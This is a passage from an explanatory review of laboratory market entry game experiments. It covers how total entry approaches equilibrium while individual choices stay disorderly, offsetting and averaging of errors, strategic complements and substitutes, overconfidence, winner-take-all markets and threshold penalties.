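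One group with aggregate information did not keep its total in the equilibrium range. Group 3 averaged 2.40 entrants over its last 50 rounds and 3.00 over its last ten. The average payoff in those ten rounds was $6.70, although anyone could have earned $8.00 by staying out. These players knew the payoff rule and had 90 rounds of practice. In a group of six, one persistent extra entrant puts entry 50% above the market's capacity, and few other players are available to offset the error by staying out more.

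Smaller amounts of excess entry were common. All six groups that knew the payoff rule averaged slightly more than 2.1 entrants over the session. In all nine groups, the average payoff per round was less than the $8.00 a player would have earned by never entering.

Duffy and Hopkins also measured each group's distance from the equilibria in blocks of ten rounds. In all three treatments, play started furthest from a pure equilibrium and ended closer to it than to either mixed equilibrium they considered. The comparison somewhat favors the pure equilibrium, because they picked the two "entrants" in each group based on who entered most in the final rounds. But the table doesn't depend on that choice, and it also shows that in six of the nine groups, at least four of the six players had fixed roles.

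### The effect of seeing who enters

Only groups that saw a list of who had entered reached a lasting pure equilibrium. Neither model predicts this difference between full and aggregate information. Under fictitious play, adding the list should have had no effect, because players in both treatments already knew everything that model requires.

Duffy and Hopkins tested whether players' decisions depended on the average gain from entering in rounds when they had entered, or on the average gain they had missed by staying out. With limited information, players responded mainly to what they had earned themselves. With aggregate or full information, they responded to what they could have earned, as in fictitious play, and their own results from entering had little or no separate effect. People evidently learn differently depending on what they can see. This explains why the limited and aggregate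 treatments might differ, but not why the list had an effect.

A player whose choices are visible might keep entering to teach the others to stay out. Duffy and Hopkins searched for this pattern, a run of losses followed by a run of gains, and found only one clear case. In the first group with full information, three players competed for the two places. All three entered in every round from 31 to 40, each earning $6.20 per round, and eventually one gave up.

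This made little sense as an investment. Each round of the contest cost a player $1.80 compared with staying out, and a secure place in the market was worth only $0.20 a round. Ten rounds cost $18, while the remaining 60 could return at most $12 to someone who shared the market with just one other entrant. The players may not have calculated this, or they may have wanted to win for its own sake. Duffy and Hopkins regard the evidence for teaching as weak.

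A simpler explanation may be that someone who sees players 3 and 6 enter ten times in a row can be fairly confident that both will enter again, and so has a much better reason to stop experimenting than someone who knows only that two players entered each time. The models can't account for this, because the players in them track payoffs but not who entered.

Each treatment had only three groups, so chance could also explain some of the difference. The six members of a group respond to one another, so they are not independent observations. One stubborn player can keep a group from settling. The third group with full information did no better by the end than two of the groups with limited information.

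### Mixing on the way to fixed roles

In *Price-Setting and Attainment of Equilibrium*, Collins, James and colleagues (2017) used both a changing and a fixed capacity in the same sessions. Groups of five students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand played 96 rounds in six blocks of 16. In each block, the capacity varied for four rounds, stayed at 3 for eight rounds and then varied for four more. Players learned how many had entered, but not who.

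In the version closest to the earlier experiments, average entry in the stable rounds was 2.75, between c − 1 and c. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player would enter in about 24 of the 48 stable rounds. Several of the 20 players came close to that, but one never entered, two entered every time, and the rest were spread in between. In the rounds where capacity varied, half of the players entered less often at some higher capacity than at a lower one, which no equilibrium predicts.

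But players became more consistent. Collins and colleagues compared each choice in the varying rounds with the same player's previous choice at the same capacity. At first, 38 percent of choices differed, but by the end only about 12 percent did. They conclude that the players were not really mixing. They describe the swings in entry as cycles, in which a crowded market pays badly and a nearly empty one pays well, and see these cycles as a stage on the way to a pure equilibrium.

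The decline in switching and the saddle-point theory both fit this account. However, groups rarely settled on a fixed set of entrants. Eight groups played the game in its usual form, with a payoff formula, and each had six stretches of eight stable rounds. The same three players entered every time in only two of those 48 stretches. When Collins and colleagues presented the same payoffs as a market with a demand schedule, this happened in five of 48.

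It rose to 13 out of 48 when players who had entered could also set their own prices. Perhaps setting prices helped players learn, even though it made the game more complicated, because it broke the symmetry between entrants. In the usual game, all entrants to a crowded market suffer the same loss, so nothing distinguishes the one who should leave. With posted prices, some may sell while another is left with an unsold unit and a much stronger reason to stay out next time.

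### Two time scales

In all these experiments, total entry approached equilibrium well before individual players settled into fixed roles, if they ever did. In *The time scales of the aggregate learning and sorting*, Perepelitsa (2015) estimated how long each process should take. He used an approach from physics, writing an equation for how a large population spreads out along a line from players who are unlikely to enter to players who are almost certain to enter, whereas Duffy and Hopkins followed every player.

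Two things move players along this line. One is a drift that pushes them in the same direction, toward staying out when too many are entering, because entry then pays badly, and toward entering when too few are. The drift is stronger the further average entry is from capacity, and it disappears when the two are equal.

The other is luck. Even when average entry is at the equilibrium level, the total varies from round to round. Players who happen to enter in quiet rounds become more inclined to enter, and those who happen to enter in crowded rounds become less inclined. Over time, this spreads the players out until most enter either almost always or almost never. If too many start to gather at one end, the drift begins again, so the total stays near capacity while the players' choices grow further apart.

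Let h be the amount by which one extra entrant changes the payoff, which is r in the notation used so far. Counted in rounds, the characteristic times are

- for the total to approach capacity: 1/(Nh)
- for sorting: 1/(Nh²).

Both formulas assume that N is large and Nh is small, so that no single round changes anyone's behavior much. With 100 players and h at 0.001, the total takes on the order of 10 rounds to settle, and the players take on the order of 10,000 rounds to sort. The same estimates hold for simple reinforcement and for fictitious play, although players who seldom enter sort somewhat faster in fictitious play, because under reinforcement they learn about entering only when they enter.

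Sorting takes 1/h times as long as the total takes to approach capacity. The number of players cancels out of this ratio, so a larger group is slower to sort, relative to its total, only if each player has less effect. That will often be true, as when one more car makes less difference on a motorway than in a narrow lane. With 1,000 players and h at 0.0001, the total would still settle in about 10 rounds, but sorting would take about 100,000 rounds.

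Perepelitsa derived the equation informally and assumed without proof how quickly luck would sort the players. Bou Dagher and colleagues proved that a closely related equation has exactly one solution from any suitable starting point and that the players in it always sort in the long run. To prove that the total also ends up near capacity, they had to assume that every player keeps at least a small chance of entering and that the steps are small enough for drift to dominate luck. The steps have to be smaller still for the total to end up inside the equilibrium range.

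These proofs are about the equation and not directly about a finite group of players. To connect the two, Bou Dagher and colleagues assume that players' propensities are independent of one another, which they consider plausible in a large group because players affect each other only through total entry.

Both equations also leave out the effect that makes mixed equilibria unstable in Duffy and Hopkins's analysis. They treat every player as facing the same expected number of other entrants, although a frequent entrant faces slightly fewer than the rest. Players in the equations sort only by chance, but the missing effect also drives them apart, so people who learned in this way could sort sooner than 1/(Nh²) suggests.

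Even so, sorting would take many rounds in a large group. Near the symmetric mixed equilibrium, the missing effect works N − 1 times more slowly than the correction of the total, however much each entrant changes the payoff. Some groups of six with full information never found a lasting equilibrium, and those that did took between 50 and 85 rounds. On this reasoning, the groups of 20 in the earlier experiments would have needed far more than 100 rounds to sort, even with a fixed capacity.

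## Why wrong individual choices can leave the total right

A group of 20 can therefore get its total about right while its members' choices are still out of equilibrium. Their mistakes could cancel out in two ways. One is offsetting, in which other players respond to a mistake by doing the opposite, and this depends on the payoffs of the game. The other is averaging, a purely statistical effect in which nobody responds but mistakes in one direction are as common as mistakes in the other.

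### Offsetting

Players in the market entry game can offset one another's deviations from equilibrium because their choices are strategic substitutes. Take 20 players and a capacity of 10, with v = 1 and r = 2, and suppose that four players always enter, perhaps because they enjoy it. If the other 16 kept entering with probability 9/19, as in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, mean entry would rise from 9.47 to 11.58. But each of the 16 would then get an average payoff of −3.21 from entering, compared with 1 from staying out, so they would do better to enter less often.

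The 16 players who are not certain to enter can stop cutting back once entering and staying out pay the same, which happens when each of them expects nine others to enter. Four of those nine are certain to enter. The other five must come, on average, from the remaining 15 players, so each enters with probability 5/15, or 1/3. Mean entry is then 4 + 16/3, or 9.33.

Four players now enter more than twice as often as before, yet total entry is slightly lower. The other 16 players still earn an average of 1 a round. The four enthusiasts earn 2.33 because each faces only 8.33 other entrants, so experience gives them no reason to change. The table shows what happens with other numbers of players who never respond.

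| Players who never respond | What the rest do | Mean total entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | Enter with probability 0.47 | 9.47 |
| 4 always enter | Enter with probability 0.33 | 9.33 |
| 8 always enter | Enter with probability 0.09 | 9.09 |
| 12 always enter | Stay out | 12 |
| 4 never enter | Enter with probability 0.60 | 9.60 |
| 8 never enter | Enter with probability 0.82 | 9.82 |
| 12 never enter | Enter | 8 |

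Offsetting fails when too few players can adjust their choices. If 12 of the 20 players always enter, the total exceeds the capacity of 10 even when the other 8 stay out, and each entrant loses 3 a round. If 12 never enter, the other 8 all enter and earn 5 each, but two places stay empty. The total can stay between 9 and 10 as long as no more than 10 players always enter and no more than 11 never do.

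Laboratory asset markets have a similar limit. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, review an experiment by Ganguly, Kagel and Moser in which an asset's value depended on whether a company had succeeded. Most traders misjudged the odds because they relied on an analyst's forecast and neglected how common success was overall.

In one treatment these traders valued the asset too low. Anyone who had judged the odds correctly could buy from them, and every trader had enough cash to buy all the units in the market. When the analyst forecast failure, the price ended much closer to the correct value than to the mistaken one. When the analyst forecast success, the two values were too close to tell which one the price was nearer. In the other treatment the mistaken traders valued the asset too high. The better-informed traders could sell only the units they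 held, because the rules did not allow selling borrowed units, and the price stayed near the mistaken value.

The number of players who have to respond depends on the market. Kluger and Wyatt built a market for six traders around a well-known probability puzzle that most people get wrong. Prices were usually close to correct if at least two of the six reasoned correctly, but only a quarter of the groups had two such traders.

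### Averaging

Averaging can make the total predictable even if nobody responds to anything. Suppose 100 people each enter independently with probability 0.6. On average 60 enter, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the total is nearly always between 50 and 70, even though each person's choice is unpredictable.

The independence matters a great deal. Let p be the probability of entry, the same for everyone, and let ρ be the correlation between any two players' choices, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if everyone always does the same thing. Each choice has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of these N variances plus a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of players, which comes to

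Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With N = 100 players who each enter with probability p = 0.6, the standard deviation of total entry is 4.9 if the correlation ρ between any two players' choices is 0, 16.2 if ρ is 0.1 and 49 if ρ is 1. The mean is 60 in all three cases.

A correlation of 0.1 between players' entry decisions is hard to notice in any one pair. If one player entered, the chance that the other did is 64 percent instead of 60. But 100 players form 4,950 pairs, and together their correlations more than triple the standard deviation of total entry. Relative to its size, the total then varies about as much as it would with nine independent players.

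Adding players does not reduce the variation in total entry much when their choices are correlated. With 10,000 players choosing independently, the standard deviation of total entry is about 0.5 percent of the population. With a correlation of 0.1 between their choices, it is 15.5 percent, almost the same as for 100 players with the same correlation. Choices can be correlated because players share a weather forecast, a popular rule of thumb or, among AI agents, a model.

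Averaging also does not remove a bias that everyone shares. If the market has room for 50 and each of the 100 players enters with probability 0.6, ten too many will enter on average. Increasing the capacity and the number of players in proportion leaves the percentage error unchanged. Fehr and Tyran raise this objection to economists who expect individual irrationality to cancel out in the aggregate. They write that random errors may more or less cancel, but the errors that psychologists have documented follow a pattern.

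Averaging can make total entry steady, but it brings the total close to the equilibrium only if the players' tendencies to enter are already centered there. In the laboratory, both the announced capacity and the players' own payoffs helped to center them.

Lasting differences between players make the total steadier still. If player i enters with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and the average of these probabilities is p, the variance of the total is

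Np(1 − p) − Σ(pᵢ − p)².

When players choose independently, differences between their entry probabilities reduce the variance of total entry by the sum of their squared deviations from the average probability. Suppose that ten of 20 players enter with probability 0.9 and the other ten with probability 0.05. The standard deviation of total entry is 1.17, compared with 2.23 if all 20 entered with the average probability of 0.475. If some players always enter and the rest never do, the standard deviation is zero. Total entry can therefore vary less in a group whose members have different habits than in a group of identical randomizers, even if none of the habits is a best reply to the others.

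Offsetting can also reduce the variance, by making correlations negative. If exactly ten of 20 players enter each round, chosen at random each time, the correlation between any two players' choices is −1/19, and the first formula gives a variance of zero.

### Definite choices that look random

The game theorist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 how players who always make a definite choice, without randomizing, can together look as if they were playing a mixed equilibrium. Economists call this purification because it replaces mixed strategies with pure ones.

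Suppose that each of the 20 players has a private reason to like or dislike entering in a given round, such as being in a good mood or having a headache. This reason changes the player's payoff from entering by an amount between −1 and +1, with every value equally likely. The amounts are independent, and each player knows only their own. A player should then enter only if their amount is above some cutoff.

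In equilibrium, a player at the cutoff expects the same payoff from entering as from staying out. With the usual payoffs and a capacity of 10, the cutoff is 0.05. A player's private amount is above 0.05 with probability 0.475, so each player expects 19 × 0.475, or 9.025, others to enter. Entering then pays an average of 0.95 before the private amount is added, so a player with an amount of 0.05 expects 1 from either choice.

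Nearly everyone in this group strictly prefers the choice they make, and nobody randomizes. But to an observer who can't see the private amounts, each of the 20 people enters with probability 0.475, very close to the 0.474 in the symmetric mixed equilibrium. If the private amounts are ten times smaller, the two probabilities agree to three decimal places.

Purification addresses the objection that a mixed equilibrium is unrealistic because people do not randomize, but it does not show that the laboratory players were playing the equilibrium. Harsanyi's players all have the right cutoff, so they enter equally often and ignore earlier rounds. The laboratory players entered at very different rates, and some reacted to recent rounds.

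The accuracy of the total also depends on the players' private reasons being independent. If all 20 players had a headache on the same day, their choices would be highly correlated and the total would swing. If each player's private reasons never changed, the same people would tend to enter every round. Someone who watched that group for an hour would see fixed roles, but with a new group of 20 each round, they would see what looked like mixing.

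### When players gain by following one another

If choices are strategic complements, a player who expects others to make a mistake gains by moving in the same direction, which makes the aggregate mistake larger instead of offsetting it.

Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, analyzed populations in which some people form expectations well and others do not. In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989) found that naive agents have a disproportionately large effect on the outcome when actions are strategic complements. Sophisticated agents have more influence when actions are substitutes.

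A simple linear case shows why. Suppose that many firms set prices, and that a firm's best price changes by b for each unit by which the average price changes. A share s of the firms naively keep their prices at a distance d above equilibrium. The rest know this and respond as well as they can. The average price then differs from equilibrium by

sd / [1 − b(1 − s)].

Suppose a fifth of the firms are naive. If b is zero, firms ignore one another and the average is off by 0.20d, which is d times the naive firms' share. If b is 0.9, the average is off by 0.71d, because each sophisticated firm's best response is to follow the naive firms most of the way. If b is −0.9, their best response is to move the other way, and the average is off by only 0.12d.

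The response is steeper in the market entry game than in either of these cases. A player should enter for certain if they expect slightly fewer than nine others to enter, and stay out if they expect slightly more. The error in the formula shrinks toward zero as b becomes more negative, which is why four stubborn entrants out of 20 could barely change the total.

It may also matter whether every agent's expectations are right or only their average is. In another 1989 paper, Haltiwanger and Waldman compared the two assumptions and found that they typically lead to systematically different equilibria. The difference grows with what they call the degree of synergism. A modeler therefore can't always treat agents whose errors average out as if they made no errors.

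### Groups of four setting prices

Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested these ideas with a different mistake, money illusion, which means judging a sum of money by its face value instead of by what it will buy. In a 2001 experiment that they describe in their review, groups of four students set prices that were strategic complements. Halfway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two thirds. This lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6 but did not change anyone's real earnings in equilibrium.

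Prices adjusted fairly quickly when the payoff tables showed real earnings, but stayed too high for a long time when the tables showed nominal earnings, which players had to divide by the average price. Fehr and Tyran then had each student play with three computers, and told the student that the computers would respond optimally. This time prices fell quickly even with the nominal tables.

Most students evidently had little money illusion themselves. They kept their prices up because they expected others to, and the human groups lost roughly half their income while prices were out of equilibrium. Individuals were nearly right when tested one at a time, but the group's average price was wrong. This is the opposite of the market entry experiments, where the total was right although individuals were not.

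A later experiment in the same series shows that the damage can be permanent. The game had a good equilibrium with low prices and a bad one with high nominal earnings but low real earnings. Groups whose payoff tables showed real earnings reached the good equilibrium, while groups whose tables showed nominal earnings drifted to the bad one. Some players tried to lead their group out by setting very low prices, but this was expensive and they gave up.

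In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, Fehr and Tyran (2007) directly compared complements and substitutes using two versions of a pricing game that differed only in how a player's best price responded to the average price of the other three players. With complements it rose as that average rose, and with substitutes it fell just as steeply. Both versions had the same equilibrium and the same loss from misjudging the others' average price by a given amount. No outcome paid better than the equilibrium, so players had nothing to gain from colluding.

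Seventy-six students at the University of Zurich played in fixed groups of four, ten groups with complements and nine with substitutes. In each of 30 rounds, they chose a whole-number price from 1 to 30 and stated the average price they expected the others to charge. After round 15, the experimenters halved the money supply, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. They handed out the new payoff tables before anyone chose again, and a fully rational group would have moved to the new equilibrium at once.

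| After the money supply halved | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Average price compared with equilibrium, first round | 1.2 below | 6.6 above |
| Average expected price compared with equilibrium, first round | 0.9 above | 8.0 above |
| Players choosing exactly the equilibrium price, first two rounds | 67% | 23% |
| Rounds in which prices differed significantly from equilibrium | None | The first 8 |

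In both versions, players chose prices close to the best reply to what they said they expected, but their expectations differed. With complements, many players expected the others to stay near the old price, and acting on this belief made it partly true.

Money illusion explains only part of the delay. When Fehr and Tyran gave other groups real payoff tables, prices with complements were still significantly too high for four rounds. They attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from a familiar number and adjust too little. With substitutes, prices never differed significantly from equilibrium, whichever table the players had.

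### Offsetting or better thinking?

The theory of offsetting predicts faster adjustment with substitutes, but the students did not adjust in the way it predicts. Fehr and Tyran simulated groups in which naive players expected last round's average price to continue and rational players predicted correctly. With four naive players, both versions reached equilibrium only in the twelfth round after the shock. Prices fell gradually with complements and swung above and below equilibrium with substitutes. When a rational player replaced one of the naive ones, prices reached equilibrium in the third round with substitutes, but only in the eleventh with complements.

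In such a mixed group, a rational player should set a price well below the new equilibrium to take advantage of naive players who are still charging too much. Nobody should go straight to the equilibrium price, but about two thirds of the students in the substitutes version did.

No single mixture of naive and rational players could reproduce both versions. The best fit with substitutes had one naive player in four. The best fit with complements had only naive players and started from the actual first-round prices. By Fehr and Tyran's measure, 49 percent of players had rational expectations after the shock with substitutes and 26 percent with complements, although the experimenters had assigned the same kind of student to each version.

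Fehr and Tyran think the size of the error explains this. Suppose three of the four players expect the old price to continue. With complements, one of these players may misjudge the others' average price by 2. With substitutes, the same player would misjudge it by 17, because players who expect high prices set very low ones. Players are more likely to notice an error of 17, and it costs them more.

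Many of the individual choices were right, so the result is only partly a case of wrong choices leaving the total right. It can still help to explain why individual play in market entry games stayed disorderly for so long. Because entry decisions are strategic substitutes, a player loses a lot by making the same mistake as the rest of the group, but very little by making one that the others have already offset.

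The effect of substitutes may be smaller than the original result suggested. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) tested in new experiments whether conspicuous entries in the payoff tables had steered players differently in the two versions. Changing these focal points reduced the difference in initial price adjustment by 59 percent but did not reverse its direction. The remaining difference seems to exist because players saw fewer strategies as viable in the substitutes version.

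The pricing groups also had 15 rounds to recover from a single shock, which is easier than recovering in most real markets. In *Limited rationality and the strategic environment*, Cooper, Schneider and Waldman (2017) studied a guessing game, in which the best number to choose depends on what the others choose. When they added repeated shocks and regularly brought in inexperienced players, convergence slowed a great deal, and they concluded that it might never be complete.

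When Cooper, Schneider and Waldman (2020) returned to the pricing game with complements, players still did not go straight to equilibrium after several identical shocks. They learned faster than in the guessing game, but newcomers slowed them down again.

The same reasoning applies to selfishness as to mistakes. Camerer and Fehr argued in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* (2006) that strategic incentives determine whether rational, self-regarding people dominate the outcome of a social interaction. A selfish minority can produce an uncooperative outcome if its behavior gives the cooperative majority a reason to copy it. A cooperative minority can also lead a selfish majority to cooperate, for example when selfish people behave well for a time to gain a reputation that makes others willing to deal with them.

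On this account, to predict what a population will do, a forecaster has to know both what percentage of its people are irrational or selfish and how the others gain by responding to them.

### What a matching total shows about equilibrium

Suppose 20 people hear that a market has a capacity of 10 and reason that there is room for half of them. Each enters with probability c/N, the capacity divided by the number of people, which here is one half. They don't consider payoffs or what the others might be thinking. On average 10 enter, with a standard deviation of 2.24, and this pattern of total entry is hard to tell apart from the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

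This rule also tracks a changing capacity. With the ten odd capacities from 1 to 19, the correlation between capacity and entry would be about 0.95, compared with 0.96 in the symmetric mixed equilibrium and the 0.91 that Rapoport observed in his final session. But the players are not in equilibrium. Each faces an average of 9.5 other entrants, so entering pays 0 on average while staying out pays 1, and any one player would do better never to enter. More data on average entry would not reveal this, because a mean of exactly c is within the equilibrium range.

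Economists have met this problem in other markets. Gode and Sunder reported in 1993 that computer programs making random bids and offers, barred only from trading at a loss, brought a laboratory market to its competitive equilibrium. Economists had derived that equilibrium by assuming that traders are rational. The programs were not rational, so the fact that a market reaches equilibrium can't show that its traders are.

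Similarly, when total entry matches the Nash prediction, this shows only that entering and staying out paid about the same on average. Many combinations of good and bad strategies would produce that result.

However, the c/N rule does not explain every result, because players can use it only if they know the capacity and the number of players. Duffy and Hopkins's groups with limited information knew neither. If they had tossed coins, they would have averaged three entrants. All three groups averaged closer to two, so some players must have stayed out because of their payoffs.

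Entry fees also make the total under the rule differ from the equilibrium total. With Seale and Olson's fees and a capacity of 10, players who followed the rule would average ten entrants instead of the eight in a pure equilibrium. Equilibrium also explained well the totals that Rapoport and colleagues observed with unequal fees, which players following the rule would not have produced.

Defenders of equilibrium can also reply that it was never meant to describe anyone's thinking. John Nash gave two interpretations of equilibrium in his 1950 doctoral thesis. In one, rational players work out what to do. In the other, which he called "mass action", players in large populations need not understand the game or be able to reason about it, as long as they gather experience of which strategies do better. Kahneman's explanation of his own experiment, that no other pattern could be sustained, is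 close to the second interpretation.

On this reading, equilibrium describes where a population must settle if enough of its members move toward whichever option has been paying better. This is a claim about the total, so disorderly individual choices do not refute it. It holds only if some players are free to respond and they do not all respond so strongly at once that they overshoot, as the four naive players did in Fehr and Tyran's simulation with substitutes. When choices are complements, a group can take a long time to reach equilibrium or end up at the wrong one.

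Experimenters could also test the claim against the c/N rule. Suppose a market has a capacity of 10, and they secretly replace four of the 20 players with computers that always enter. If the other 16 players followed the rule, they would enter half the time, and mean entry would be 12. If they responded to their payoffs instead, they would gradually enter less often, and mean entry should fall to between 9 and 10. With 12 such computers, mean entry would be 16 under the rule, and it could not fall below 12 however well the other eight players learned, because the computers would always enter.

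## Experiments in which total entry missed the prediction

In several experiments, total entry differed from the equilibrium prediction. Sometimes this happened in players' first decisions, before they had results to learn from. Other differences appeared when experimenters changed the payoffs by making them depend on skill or luck, by penalizing entrants to a market with too few firms, or by adding so much noise that players could hardly tell a good choice from a bad one.

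### The first ten rounds

In the first ten rounds of Seale and Olson's basic game, players faced each of the ten capacities once. The table shows average entry in those rounds and in the last ten for the three groups that played the game, at six of the capacities. The last two columns are calculated from two models of inexperienced play.

| Capacity | Symmetric mixed equilibrium | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | Quantal response | Cognitive hierarchy |
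|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 9.7 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| 11 | 10.5 | 14.0 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| 15 | 14.7 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| 17 | 16.8 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 15.3 |

Too many players entered at capacities of 3 and 5, and too few at 15. Economists have two main explanations for this pattern.

One explanation is quantal response equilibrium, in which players usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the difference in payoff is smaller. As Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, players' beliefs still match how the others behave, including their mistakes. Goeree and Holt apply the idea to market entry in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Binary-Choice Games*. Suppose that if entering pays d more than staying out on average, a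 player enters with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1d)). If the others played the symmetric mixed equilibrium, d would be zero and this player would enter half the time, whatever the capacity. Noise therefore pulls total entry toward half the group. With a capacity of 5, an average of 7.2 players enter, compared with 4.2 in the mixed equilibrium. Each player expects 6.9 others to enter, so entering pays 5.7 less than staying out, but each still enters 36 percent of the time.

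The other explanation is the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players reason to different depths and each believes that everyone else reasons less far. Some players choose at random, one-step players respond to random players, two-step players respond to a mixture of both, and so on. An average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games, which implies that 22 percent of players choose at random. With a capacity of 5, one-step players stay out because they expect 9.5 others to enter. Two-step players enter because they believe that most of the others are one-step players and expect only 3.8 entrants. Players who reason further stay out because they expect about seven or more. In total, 7.3 players enter.

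The cognitive hierarchy model also helps explain why entry followed capacity in Rapoport's experiment even in the session without feedback, where nobody could react to a crowded market. In this model, players who think ahead offset the mistakes they expect from others before anyone has seen a result.

Neither model explains why only 3.7 players entered at a capacity of 9 but 14 entered at 11. All three groups showed much the same pattern, so it was probably not chance. A player who only compared the capacity with half the group would stay out at 9 and enter at 11, and perhaps many players began that way. The pattern didn't last. Across all the versions of the game that Seale and Olson ran, total entry differed from equilibrium by an average of 1.9 players in the first ten rounds and 0.7 in the last ten.

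### When profits depend on skill

In the standard game, all entrants earn the same. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo made earnings depend on rank, because business founders usually believe that they are better than their competitors. The c highest-ranked entrants divided $50, and every other entrant lost $10. Players who stayed out neither gained nor lost money.

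If c + 5 players enter, the five losers lose $50 between them, which cancels the winners' gains. The average entrant then earns nothing, so entry should stop at roughly this number. With a capacity of 4, for example, nine entrants would break even as a group. If twelve entered, eight of them would lose $10 each, and the group would lose $30 overall.

Players' ranks depended on chance in some rounds and, in others, on how well they did on a quiz or a set of puzzles, which they completed only after making all their entry decisions. Some sessions used ordinary recruits. For others, the experimenters announced in advance that skill at answering trivia questions would affect earnings, so the people who came tended to think they were good at trivia.

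More players entered when skill counted, and profits were lower. The effect was strongest among players who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, and entrants in those sessions lost money on average in the skill rounds.

Camerer and Lovallo asked players in every round to forecast how many would enter. Players generally foresaw the high number of entrants, so underestimating the competition does not seem to explain the excess entry. Many expected the entrants as a group to lose money but entered anyway because they expected to be among the winners.

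Camerer and Lovallo called the mistake reference group neglect. A trivia expert who volunteers for a trivia contest may be right to think they know more than most people. But the other volunteers are experts too, and a player who ignores this will overestimate their rank. Players could not discover this mistake during the session because they saw how many people had entered but not how they had ranked.

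People do not always overrate themselves in this way. *Explaining excess entry in winner-take-all markets* (Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni, 2022) reviews later experiments in which task difficulty made a large difference. Moore and Cain (2007) found that too many players entered when the task was easy, but not when it was hard. People who find a quiz easy tend to forget that others do too. On a hard quiz, they notice their own difficulties more than other people's, so they underestimate their rank.

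Either way, players err in the same direction because they all face the same task. A player who judges their own rank accurately could profit from the others' mistake by staying out of the easy contest, but one person staying out has little effect on total entry if most of the others are overconfident.

Overconfidence may also persist partly because people can avoid having their skill tested. In a 2019 experiment by Brilon and colleagues, which Laferrière and colleagues also review, overconfidence persisted when players could send signals about their skill and opt out of competing, but disappeared when they had to compete.

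### When one entrant takes everything

Too many players can also enter when skill plays no part. In 2008 Urs Fischbacher and Christian Thöni reported excess entry into a market in which a random draw gave one entrant all the revenue. They had no comparison group in which entrants shared the revenue, so they could not be sure that the prize structure caused the excess entry.

Laferrière and colleagues added that comparison. They had 154 students play in groups of 14. Players who stayed out earned 45 points each. The market was worth 155 points in total with three entrants, 175 with four and 200 with six. In the shared version, entrants divided this sum equally. In the winner-take-all version, the computer drew a random number for each entrant and gave the whole sum to the entrant with the highest. Each group played both versions for 20 rounds.

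The two games are the same for a player who cares only about average earnings. Three entrants earn an average of 51.7 points each and four earn 43.8, so the pure equilibria have three entrants. The symmetric mixed equilibrium has an average of 3.52 entrants, and no equilibrium averages more than 3.80. Players who dislike risk should enter the winner-take-all market less often than the shared one.

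Players entered the winner-take-all market more often than the shared market, with an average of 6.08 entrants compared with 4.39. By the last two rounds, entry into the shared market was no longer significantly different from the prediction, but entry into the winner-take-all market was still too high. With six entrants in that market, each gave up a certain 45 points for a one-in-six chance of 200, which is worth 33.3 points on average.

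Laferrière and colleagues tested several possible reasons:

- Players might have underestimated the competition. But they guessed the number of other entrants before every round, and on average their guesses were only 0.1 too low.
- They might have thought that they could influence the draw. To measure this, the experimenters asked how much players would pay to keep a lottery symbol they had picked, although every symbol had the same chance. The bids did not predict who entered too often.
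- They might have enjoyed beating other people. But new players took the gamble just as often when they had no opponents and the number of "entrants" came from recordings of earlier groups. They chose it 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 45.8 percent in the original game.

The remaining explanation was that people treat small probabilities as if they were larger, a central part of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. Someone who treats a one-in-six chance as if it were 22.5 percent would value that chance of winning 200 points as much as a certain 45 points. The experimenters measured how players weighed probabilities in separate lottery choices and found that players whose choices fitted prospect theory accounted for most of the excess entry.

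Other players responded to how many others entered, and about a quarter of them entered no more than twice in 20 rounds. But if six of the 14 are willing to take a one-in-six chance of 200 points, the other eight can't reduce entry below six even if they always stay out. So the players may not have coordinated badly. They knew how many others would enter, and enough of them thought the gamble was worth taking. The equilibrium prediction failed because it was calculated as if players valued the gamble at its average payoff.

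### A market that needs enough entrants

In the threshold version of Seale and Olson's game, entrants paid a penalty if the number of entrants fell below a threshold. One group of 20 players had a threshold of 5, and another had a threshold of 10. Both groups played 100 rounds.

With a threshold of 10, the second group filled large markets almost to capacity. An average of 13 players entered when the capacity was 14, and entry passed the threshold in every market with a capacity of at least 14. At capacities of 10, 11 and 12, a few players entered in the first ten rounds and lost money, and nobody entered those markets again.

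The market with a capacity of 13 failed more slowly. Ten players entered it the first time it came up, just enough to avoid the penalty. Eight entered the next time, then four, then two, and by the end nobody did. The group with a threshold of 5 almost always filled markets with a capacity of 8 or more, but never got five entrants into one with a capacity of 5, 6 or 7.

An empty market is also an equilibrium in this game, because a player who enters alone incurs the penalty. Each small market therefore had a good equilibrium, in which it was nearly full, and a bad one, in which it was empty. The theory doesn't predict which one a group will reach.

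Ordinary variation in entry may explain why small markets failed and large ones did not. In the three groups that played without a threshold, fewer than ten players entered in 7 of the 30 rounds with a capacity of 11, in 5 of the 30 with a capacity of 13, and never with a capacity of 15. Such a shortfall attracts more entrants in the basic game, but with a threshold of 10 it brings a penalty, which gives the entrants a reason to leave.

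The correlation between capacity and entry was only slightly lower in the two groups with thresholds, where it averaged 0.93 and 0.92, than in the basic game, where it ranged from 0.93 to 0.96. This was despite three of the ten markets in the group with the higher threshold being empty for the last 90 rounds.

Uncertainty about capacity weakened the fit between total entry and the prediction far less. The correlation was 0.94 with three possible capacities and 0.91 with five, and players entered as if capacity were certain to be the middle value.

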